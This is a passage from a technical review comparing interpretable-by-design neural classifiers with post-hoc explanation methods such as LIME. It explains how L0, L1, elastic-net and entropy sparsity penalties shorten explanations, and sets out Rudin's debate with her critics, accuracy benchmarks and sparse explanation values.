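# Interpretable-by-design versus post-hoc explanation of neural classifiers: how sparsity penalties shorten explanations

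## Explaining a classifier by design or afterwards, and how a penalty shortens the explanation

A neural classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a bird species or a loan application to "high risk" or "low risk". Its predictions come from a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned during training. People affected by a prediction, and engineers looking for faults, often want to know why the model made it. Post-hoc explanation leaves the trained model as it is and uses a separate method to explain its predictions. In a model that is interpretable by design, the prediction procedure itself, or a stated part of it, serves as the explanation. This helps only if the procedure is short enough to read, and the usual way to shorten it is to add a sparsity penalty, which is a term in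 the training objective that grows with the number or size of the parts the model uses.

### Why the weights alone explain nothing

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) describe a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. The extractor turns the raw input into a list of numbers, called features. For each class, the decision layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds the products to get a score. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The ResNet-50 image classifier in their experiments computes 2,048 features per image. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so its decision layer alone has about two million weights.

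Anyone with a copy of the network can print all its weights. But as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly and still cannot tell why those operations produce the behaviour they see. This is partly because there are so many weights, and partly because the values they multiply may have no plain meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the single neuron is a poor unit for human understanding, since one neuron in an image classifier can respond both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) qualified this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that researchers can describe a language model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders,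 which are auxiliary networks built to split a model's activity into more readable pieces. Even readable units don't help much, though, if there are two million weights on them.

### One example of each route

The best-known post-hoc method is probably LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one prediction at a time and needs only the ability to run the classifier. For a text, it works like this:

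1. Write the text as a list of the words present in it.
2. Make many variants by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls off with its distance from the original text.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, using at most $K$ words.

The $K$ words and their coefficients are the explanation. In the LIME paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME limits the list to $K$ items because a reader cannot follow a prediction with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every coefficient can be inspected. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

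The doctor reads a description of the small linear model, which imitates the classifier on inputs close to one patient's data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the imitation can fail. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that matches it there. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of which image patches are present or absent cannot express the reason.

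For the other route, take an invented risk score with three inputs, in which the model computes

$$\text{risk} = 0.7 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.2 \times \text{loan size} + 0 \times \text{years at address}.$$

Here the same formula produces the score and explains it. A neural classifier can have this property in its last step. Wong and colleagues keep the feature extractor of a trained network and replace the dense decision layer with one in which most weights are zero. Although they fit the new layer after the network's original training, the resulting model counts as interpretable by design because the sparse layer makes the predictions. The extractor is still opaque, which is why the definition above allows for "a stated part" of the procedure. Concept bottleneck models go further by naming the features. The network first scores concepts such as "striped wing", then predicts the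 class from those scores alone.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms of "self-interpretable". Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) stress in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* that post-hoc methods such as LIME generally put no constraint on the classifier, while by-design methods build constraints into its architecture and training.

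### The penalised loss

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the prediction error small. With a sparsity penalty it minimises a sum:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much error training allows in exchange for a smaller penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the model trains as usual. At a large enough $\lambda$ every weight is zero and the model's output does not depend on its input. Solvers often compute a series of models between these extremes, called the regularisation path, and the developer picks one. Some developers pick by accuracy on held-out data, while others aim for a particular explanation length. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes choosing $\lambda$ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

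LIME's objective has the same form. Its error term measures how badly the linear stand-in approximates the classifier, and its penalty is zero up to $K$ words and infinite beyond. A penalty can therefore shorten an explanation whether it is built into the model or produced afterwards. In LIME the penalty changes only the stand-in, whereas in a model that is interpretable by design it changes the model's predictions.

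### Counting weights: L0

The most literal penalty is the number of nonzero weights, written $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ and called the L0 norm. Every nonzero weight adds the same penalty, whatever its size. The count is hard to minimise, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) explain in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The count is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope gives no direction for changing a weight. Trying every combination of zero and nonzero weights is also infeasible, because 2,048 weights allow $2^{2048}$ combinations, a number with 617 digits.

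Their solution is a relaxation, a smooth problem that stands in for the discrete one. They multiply each weight by a random gate. If a gate were simply 1 with probability $\pi$ and 0 otherwise, the expected count would be the sum of the $\pi$'s, which is smooth, but the prediction error would still depend on a draw that jumps between 0 and 1. The hard-concrete gate gets round this. It draws a number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution that training can shift, stretches the range so that it runs from, for example, −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. Clipping produces exact zeros, and the draws that land in between still give gradient descent a slope to follow. The penalty becomes the sum, over all gates, of the probability of being nonzero:

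$$\sum_j \text{Sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right),$$

where $\log\alpha_j$ is the adjustable location of gate $j$, $\beta$ sets how sharply the draws crowd towards the two ends, and $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are the ends of the stretched range. With the range above, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\log\alpha_j = 0$, a gate is nonzero about 77% of the time. Training pushes $\log\alpha_j$ down for weights that do little to reduce the error. After training the randomness goes, each gate takes a fixed value, and weights with a gate of 0 drop out.

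### Why L1 gives exact zeros

The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is a simpler substitute. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed it for linear regression under the name lasso, partly to make models easier to interpret, because an analyst with many predictors often wants to see the few that matter most.

The zeros follow from a short calculation, which Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007) give in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*. Take one feature, scaled to have mean zero and a sum of squares of one, and let $b$ be the coefficient that least squares would assign to it without any penalty. With half the squared error as the loss, the penalised problem reduces to choosing $\beta$ to minimise

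$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|.$$

Suppose $b$ is positive. To the right of zero, the slope of this expression is $\beta - b + \lambda$. If $b$ is larger than $\lambda$, the slope vanishes at $\beta = b - \lambda$, and that is the answer. If $b$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive all the way down to zero, so shrinking $\beta$ always pays. Left of zero the slope is $\beta - b - \lambda$, which is negative, so going past zero makes things worse again. The minimum sits exactly at zero. Negative values of $b$ mirror this, and one formula covers every case:

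$$\hat\beta = \text{sign}(b)\cdot\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With several features it applies to each one separately, provided they are uncorrelated.

Suppose the unpenalised coefficients in the risk score were 0.8 for missed payments, 0.3 for loan size and 0.05 for years at address. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they become 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which gives the formula shown earlier. At $\lambda = 0.4$ they become 0.4, 0 and 0. The table compares the L1 penalty with other penalties applied to the same three coefficients. "Squared" is half the sum of the squared coefficients, the penalty used in ridge regression, and the elastic net is an even mixture of the L1 and squared penalties.

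| Penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Squared | 0.727, 0.273, 0.045 | 0.571, 0.214, 0.036 |
| Elastic net, half and half | 0.714, 0.238, 0 | 0.5, 0.083, 0 |
| L0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The squared penalty never produces a zero here, because its pull on a weight fades as the weight gets small, while the pull of L1 stays at $\lambda$ right up to zero. L0 leaves the survivors alone. (A given $\lambda$ is not equally strict under different penalties, so the rows are worth comparing for their pattern only. L0 at $\lambda = 0.04$ would keep 0.8 and 0.3 and drop the rest.)

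The L1 penalty also shrinks each surviving weight by the same amount, $\lambda$, whatever its size, which changes the weights' proportions. Missed payments counted 2.7 times as much as loan size before the penalty and 3.5 times as much after it. *L-PASSO* (2026) analyses a logarithmic penalty whose shrinkage approaches zero as the weight grows. LIME avoids the problem more crudely, by using the lasso only to pick its $K$ features and then refitting their coefficients by plain least squares.

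Real features are usually correlated, and then no single formula gives all the weights. Friedman and colleagues cycle through the features, soft-thresholding each against what the others leave unexplained, until the weights stop changing. Weights can still end at exactly zero. Tibshirani illustrates why with two weights. A fixed budget for $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2|$ confines them to a square standing on its corner, the curves of equal error are ellipses, and the ellipse that first touches the square often does so at a corner, where one weight is zero. A budget for $\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2$ gives a circle, which has no corners. Classifiers normally replace squared error with cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities. Much the same rule then applies, with a weight staying at zero as long as moving it off zero would reduce the error at a rate no greater than $\lambda$.

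### Mixing and spreading: elastic net and entropy

When two features carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, while the squared penalty keeps both and pulls their coefficients together, as *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* notes. The elastic net combines the two:

$$R_\alpha(\beta) = (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1,$$

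where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all squared) to 1 (all L1). Wong and colleagues use it for their decision layers, and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* sets $\alpha$ to 0.99, which is the lasso with a small stabiliser. The behaviour with correlated features matters for how one reads the result. A concept missing from a sparse explanation may still be informative about the class; it may just have had a close substitute that the penalty kept.

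An entropy penalty works on shares. In the method of Barbiero and colleagues, each concept gets a relevance score, the sum of the absolute weights leading out of it. A softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one) converts the scores for a class into shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$, and the penalty for that class is the entropy of the shares:

$$\mathcal{H}(\alpha) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j.$$

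The entropy of the shares is lowest, at zero, when one concept has the entire share, and highest, at $\log k$, when all $k$ concepts have equal shares. For four concepts, equal shares give 1.39, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Because the shares sum to one, one concept's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. Barbiero and colleagues considered an L1 penalty on the same relevance scores, but found that it did not lower the scores of concepts unrelated to the class enough.

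A softmax share can get close to zero without reaching it, so the method needs a cut-off to shorten the explanation. It divides every share by the largest and multiplies each concept's input by the result. It then leaves out of the written explanation any concept whose rescaled share is below 0.5. A concept with a rescaled share of 0.4 is left out, but its input, multiplied by 0.4, still enters the prediction.

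### Short models and short decisions

Most of the penalties above act on the whole model. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) points out that an L1 penalty on a concept layer switches a concept off for every image or for a whole class. Its method instead learns which concepts to switch on or off for each image. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) also consider individual cases in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, where they observe that a person refused a loan does not care about variables that played no part in the refusal.

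Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, turn this into a measure, the sparse explanation value. It compares the applicant with a reference, such as the typical values in the population, and counts the fewest features that must change from one's values to the other's to flip the prediction. In their example, the model predicts high risk for an applicant who rents, wants more than $10,000 and finished high school, and low risk for a reference person who has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to change the prediction to high risk, so the value is 1 when it measures what would suffice for the refusal. Two of the applicant's features have to change before the prediction becomes low risk, so the value is 2 when it measures what would undo the refusal. The count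 of 1 is closely related to the sufficient reason, a set of inputs that settles the prediction while the others vary in a stated way. Neither count depends on the model's total number of features, and training can target them directly through an added loss term.

### What "length" counts

What is counted depends on the form of the explanation. The table draws mainly on *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which covers networks that compare an input with prototypes, typical image parts learned in training.

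| Form of explanation | What the count covers |
|---|---|
| Linear layer over features or concepts | nonzero weights, in total or per class |
| Feature attribution, as in LIME | features above a relevance threshold |
| Decision tree | depth, nodes or leaves |
| Rules | rules, or conditions per rule |
| Prototypes, whole model | prototypes with at least one nonzero weight |
| Prototypes, one image | prototypes with more than a tenth of the top similarity |
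| Graph | nodes and edges |
| Examples | examples shown |
| Text | words or sentences |

The table also reflects the distinction between explaining a model and explaining a single decision. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) contrasts showing a whole tree with showing only the path one input takes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) contrasts two measures for concept models: NEC, the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class, and NCC, the average number of concepts needed to cover a set share of a class score.

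*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also distinguishes an explanation's absolute length (size) from its relative length (sparsity). The label-free concept models use 25 to 35 weights per class, which is between 0.7% and 15% of all the weights, depending on how many concepts the model has. The relative length can therefore vary widely while the reader's task stays about the same.

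Comparing counts across rows of the table is even riskier. *FunnyBirds* (2023), a test set of synthetic bird images for explanation methods, leaves compactness out of its automatic scores because a heat map laid over a picture takes up a lot of memory but a person can understand it at a glance, while a complex formula takes up very little memory and can be too hard for the same person to understand.

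## The argument for models that explain themselves, and the replies to it

The best-known argument for building explanations into the model comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she urged developers to use interpretable models instead of black boxes for decisions about bail, parole or medical care. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret, and an explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. Several of the replies depend on whether post-hoc explanations have to fit that definition.

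### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin argues. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation to make predictions and wouldn't need the black box. So an explanation used alongside a black box must differ from it on some inputs, and readers can't be sure that their own case isn't one of them.

This holds for any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. But developers may find a better short model by working on a trained black box than by building one from scratch. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) took sets of 5 to 30 rules from a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The rules consistently predicted better than tree-based models of the same size built directly from the data. A developer who deploys the rules and discards the ensemble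 has a model that is interpretable by design, even though the rules were extracted after training.

The argument also does not apply to an explanation that states only a limited fact. In the loan example of the previous section, one explanation of the refusal was that an otherwise typical person who wanted the larger loan would also get a high-risk prediction. This describes a single run of the model, which anyone with access can repeat. It can be exactly true without making the model redundant, because it gives the prediction for only one input.

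*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers the case where the company that explains a decision has different interests from the person who receives the explanation. Local explanations are ambiguous enough that the company can pick whichever suits it unnoticed. An outsider can at best test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. Checking that an explanation is true therefore answers Rudin's point about error, but it doesn't prevent the company from choosing the true explanation that suits it.

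### Matching predictions for different reasons

An explanation's fidelity is the share of a model's predictions that it reproduces. Rudin then argues that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong in one case out of ten, and that because readers can't tell whether theirs is that case, they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This seems too strong for someone who has both the explanation and the black box, because they can run both on the case at hand and discard the explanation if the predictions differ. A defendant or a patient rarely has both. The more serious problem is that even when the predictions match, the explanation's reasons may differ from the black box's.

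Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that labels people high-risk because they are black. The second model would have high fidelity but poor faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the first model computes. Rudin makes the same criticism of the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and suggests calling such second models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

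This criticism applies directly to explanations from a second model fitted to past records, in which race, age and history vary together. A method that changes one input and reruns the black box avoids this mistake, because changing the recorded race doesn't affect the output of a model that ignores race. But even a correct list of influential inputs can leave out most of what a reader wants to know. Rudin shows a photograph with two saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a score. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so a reader can't learn from them why the network preferred one label.

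Rudin also objects that an explained black box gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one. This is right if the explanation is itself a model, but much weaker if it is a single fact that can be checked just by running the black box. Two practical points hold in either case. First, a judge who has information about a case from outside the data needs to know whether the score already counts it. A transparent model shows this directly, whereas a list cut off at $K$ items omits minor inputs as well as unused ones. Second, long input forms lead to typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of error, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. This favors a model with few inputs, since a short explanation of a long model leaves the form just as long.

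### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

This argument would matter less if readable models predicted much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. A single task on which a readable model does as well as any other would be enough to prove that, but Rudin also makes a stronger, conditional claim that matters more in practice. Rudin holds that neural networks and boosted trees often perform no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules on structured data with meaningful features (tables with columns such as age or number of missed payments), when the data is well prepared.

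Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is one participant's account of one project, and a post-hoc explanation might have exposed some of the same errors. Still, benchmarks miss this kind of improvement because they keep the data fixed.

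Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven common machine-learning models with seven generalised additive models on twenty tabular datasets. A generalised additive model makes a prediction by adding up one curve per feature, so a reader can inspect each curve. After 68,500 runs, including an extensive search over each model's settings, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

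Additive models do less well on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. It represents them with the explainable boosting machine, which learns the curves with boosted trees and can add terms for pairs of features. TabArena rates methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A default random forest (another ensemble of decision trees) gets 1,000 points, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one method beats the other (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The third column below is calculated with the standard Elo formula. "Improvability" is how much lower the best method's error on each dataset is than the listed method's, on average. All four rows use tuned models, each blended from several versions.

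| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | – | 14.4% |

A blend of several additive models is also harder to read than one, and the single tuned explainable boosting machine had an Elo rating of only 1,236. So the black boxes win most of the time. But Elo ratings treat narrow and wide wins the same, and the last column better shows the size of the gap. If the explainable boosting machine had an error of 0.100 on a dataset, the best method on that dataset would have an error of about 0.086.

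On some problems the performance gap is very small. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on 88,413 survey respondents. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for TabICL. The explainable model met the study's preset margin of 0.005 for being no worse than each competitor. It also scored everyone in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

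TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new one without further training. Such models have raised the accuracy that interpretable models have to match since Rudin wrote. *TabTune* (2025) puts their usual gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In the November 2026 TabArena results that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, opaque foundation models hold the top places, and Kumo-Tabular leads with a rating of 1,957. Ratings depend on which methods take part, so this one doesn't belong in the table above. Some researchers are using foundation models to build readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which outputs the curves of an additive model in one pass. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling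 Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which combinations of features an additive model should include.

Additive models are readable in form but not necessarily short. An explainable boosting machine with 100 features can have 100 curves. These comparisons therefore measure the disadvantage of requiring a readable form, but provide little evidence about the further disadvantage of adding a sparsity penalty. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about sparsity, though it included no black boxes. Across 216 datasets and sixteen interpretable methods, those that optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train. For classification, the methods had no stable ranking, so a developer can't tell from a dataset's general characteristics which readable model to try first.

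There is less evidence for neural classifiers. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable network for tables that uses a sparse autoencoder, matched XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, on two datasets and scored slightly below it on another. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. Images don't meet Rudin's condition that features be meaningful, because a pixel, unlike an age or an income, has no meaning on its own. For language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making the weights sparser makes models more interpretable but less capable. The "myth" claim looks roughly right for many tables, if one accepts small losses in accuracy, but it is unproven elsewhere.

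### What post-hoc explanations are good for

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the black box but deny that this makes them useless. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that hospitals rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement. On their view, a doctor needs functional understanding, which means being able to predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed.

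They back this with a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave only its prediction. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore help people without reproducing the model's computation. But Rudin's argument is about the choice between explaining a model afterward and using an interpretable one, and the study doesn't show whether an equally accurate interpretable system would have helped more.

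The comparison with human experts has the same weakness. A developer can sometimes rebuild a classifier so that its stated reasons are its actual ones, which nobody can do with a radiologist. Hatherley and colleagues also concede more in a footnote than in the main text. A manager turns down a proposal, citing the budget, when the real reason is fear for their own position. The budget may be a good reason, but finding the money won't change the decision. A loan applicant who acts on an unfaithful explanation faces the same problem.

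*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes, more modestly, to treat a local explanation as a tool with limits, state those limits and test it within them. Rudin would probably not object to this as a way of studying a model. Whether it is good enough for a parole decision depends on the test results, and a later section reports several poor ones.

### The part that stays opaque

Critics can argue that many neural models that count as interpretable by design, such as those with a sparse final layer over an opaque feature extractor, fall short of Rudin's own standard. Rudin partly allows for this by describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints on their form. *XNNTab* likewise distinguishes "partially" from "fully" interpretable models. The 2025 review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*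 cites a study of real policy problems in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2024) agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, pointing out that different methods often disagree about the same prediction. But they expect people to keep preferring deep networks to traditional interpretable models, so they call for deep networks that are interpretable from the start. They want the explanations to arrive within seconds, be accurate, suggest something the user can do, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases.

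In InterpretCC, one of their designs, a gating layer selects a few features, or a few groups of related features, for each input, and a sparsity penalty keeps the selection small. Separate sub-networks then make the prediction from the selected features alone, so Swamy and colleagues say that the explanation is certain to be accurate.

InterpretCC guarantees that an unselected feature's value never reaches the sub-networks, which a post-hoc list can't guarantee. But this is a narrower promise than "the model explains itself" suggests. The sub-networks are ordinary neural networks, so the user learns which features went in but not what happened to them, which was Rudin's objection to saliency maps. The gating layer also reads the full input, so a feature it doesn't select can still influence which features it does select.

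### Guessing the right parts

In the LessWrong post *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?*, the researcher John Wentworth makes a different argument against the by-design programme, written as a dialogue with two optimists. The first suggests training tree-shaped models because trees are readable. Wentworth answers that researchers tried this in the 2000s with random forests, which performed unimpressively by today's standards and were internally messy. The second suggests an L1 penalty with some refinements. Wentworth agrees that the world contains a lot of sparsity, but replies that "Sparsity does not imply L1 norm" and that it does not determine which quantities in a network should be sparse.

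Both replies rest on the idea that the world has a preferred ontology, a natural way of dividing it into parts, which a trained network partly picks up. Choosing an architecture or a penalty in advance means guessing that ontology. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. Learning that the map is wrong doesn't reveal where the streets are, so adjusting it won't help.

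A researcher behind recent work on sparse circuits disputed this in the comments, arguing that the features found by sparse autoencoders seem closer to meaningful concepts than single neurons do, even though the method relies on the crude assumption that few features are active at a time. If an assumption had to be nearly perfect to be useful, the autoencoders would have found random sparse garbage. Requiring the connections between features to be sparse as well improved the results further. Another commenter argued that a weak penalty would leave the network as messy as before, while a strong one would make training take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. The researcher called that range pessimistic because nobody had yet tried hard to make the method efficient.

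A third commenter had spent months making a DNA language model more readable, and had hoped to find one neuron for each known binding site. Instead, the model had a group of neurons for each site, with each neuron active at one position along the site. Many of the neurons were easy to interpret afterwards, but the commenter could not have guessed this arrangement beforehand. This supports Wentworth's point about guessing, but it also shows that a readable architecture can be useful before anyone knows the right parts.

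Rudin's claim is strongest, and Wentworth's objection weakest, when people have already defined the features. In a table of loan applications, the features are quantities such as income, debt and missed payments, and a sparsity penalty only selects among them. With images or text, the model also has to learn the features during training, and the penalty can produce a short list of the wrong ones.

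### Short explanations without a short model

Rudin helped develop the middle position that a model with many parts may still allow a short, true explanation of a single decision. The sparse explanation value (SEV) from the previous section has an exact definition.

Let $x$ be the applicant's list of $p$ feature values and $r$ the reference's. For every string $b$ of $p$ zeros and ones, let $x_b$ be the mixture that takes feature $j$ from the applicant where $b_j = 1$ and from the reference where $b_j = 0$. The classifier $f$ outputs 1 (high risk) for the applicant and 0 (low risk) for the reference. Then

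$$\text{SEV}^+ = \min_b\ \{\text{number of ones in } b : f(x_b) = 1\},$$

$$\text{SEV}^- = \min_b\ \{\text{number of zeros in } b : f(x_b) = 0\}.$$

SEV⁺ counts the features that would be enough for the refusal, and SEV⁻ counts the features that would have to change to undo it. Three features give eight mixtures, and the results for the earlier loan example are as follows.

| Housing | Loan | Education | Values from the applicant | Predicted risk |
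|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | smaller | bachelor's | 0 | low |
| rent | smaller | bachelor's | 1 | low |
| mortgage | larger | bachelor's | 1 | high |
| mortgage | smaller | high school | 1 | low |
| rent | larger | bachelor's | 2 | high |
| rent | smaller | high school | 2 | high |
| mortgage | larger | high school | 2 | high |
| rent | larger | high school | 3 | high |

The table gives the same SEV⁺ of 1 and SEV⁻ of 2 as before. It also shows that the applicant could undo the refusal in two ways, by changing housing and loan or by changing loan and education. Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one to send.

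Ordinary models already have low SEV. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features, Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network without considering explanation length, and its average SEV⁺ was 1.04 and its average SEV⁻ 1.58. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty reached 1.00 and 1.29. On US census data, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the L1 penalty set 88% of the coefficients to zero, and the average SEV⁺ was 1.95. A linear model trained for low SEV⁺ reached 1.00 with no zero coefficients.

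The loss term that trains a model for a low SEV⁻ is

$$\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\max\Big(\min_{j}\ g(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } r_j),\ 0.5\Big),$$

where $g$ is the predicted probability of high risk and the sum runs over the $n^+$ people the model rates high-risk. Suppose that moving one feature at a time to the reference leaves an applicant's probability at 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6. The term takes the lowest, 0.6, and training pushes it down. Once it falls below 0.5, that single change flips the prediction, SEV⁻ is 1 and the term stops rewarding further reductions. A multiplier plays the part of $\lambda$, and another term keeps the reference itself on the low-risk side.

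For a neural network on the census data, this kind of training cut the average SEV⁺ from 2.97 to 1.01, while test accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. Training that targeted SEV⁻ instead cut the average SEV⁻ from 1.21 to 1.03, with 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues call such losses negligible, but TabTune reports that foundation models outperform boosted trees by margins that start at about two points. Training also took more than twice as long.

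Some features don't belong in an explanation because the person affected can't change them. Using data about reoffending, Sun and colleagues barred sex and age from the explanations of a linear model. They found that for 34% of the high-risk predictions, no change to the remaining features could flip the result. Retraining the model reduced that share to 3% and the average number of features in an explanation from 3.20 to 1.28, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The model can still use a barred feature, so leaving it out of explanations may hide a bias.

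The count also depends on the reference. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun and colleagues describe a 21-year-old who would get a loan if their credit history were 15 years long instead of 3. The explanation is short and true of the model, but unrealistic, because the applicant would have to have had credit since the age of six. A more distant reference tends to give a smaller count and a less realistic explanation. Sun and colleagues therefore use several references within the low-risk group, so that each applicant has a closer one, and keep changing features until the result resembles a plausible member of that group.

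For decision trees, every low-risk leaf can serve as a reference. A search through all sparse trees with nearly the best accuracy found some with an average count of exactly 1.00 and no loss of performance. All versions of the method still change features as if they were independent, and ruling out changes that could not happen separately requires knowing which features cause which.

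## Mathematical results on the cost of short explanations

The benchmarks in the previous section gave mixed results on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. One theoretical explanation is that requiring readability has two opposite effects on error, and which one is larger depends on the data. Requiring readability can also take more computation, because the best short model, or the shortest true explanation of a long one, may be very hard to find.

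### Interpretability as a restriction

Interpretability has no agreed definition. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume only that someone can judge whether each classifier in a set $\mathcal{H}$ is interpretable. The interpretable classifiers form a subset $\mathcal{H}_I$, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves. Training then picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples, either from $\mathcal{H}$ or from $\mathcal{H}_I$.

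If $R(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ on new cases and $\hat h$ is the classifier that training picks from $\mathcal{H}$, then

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

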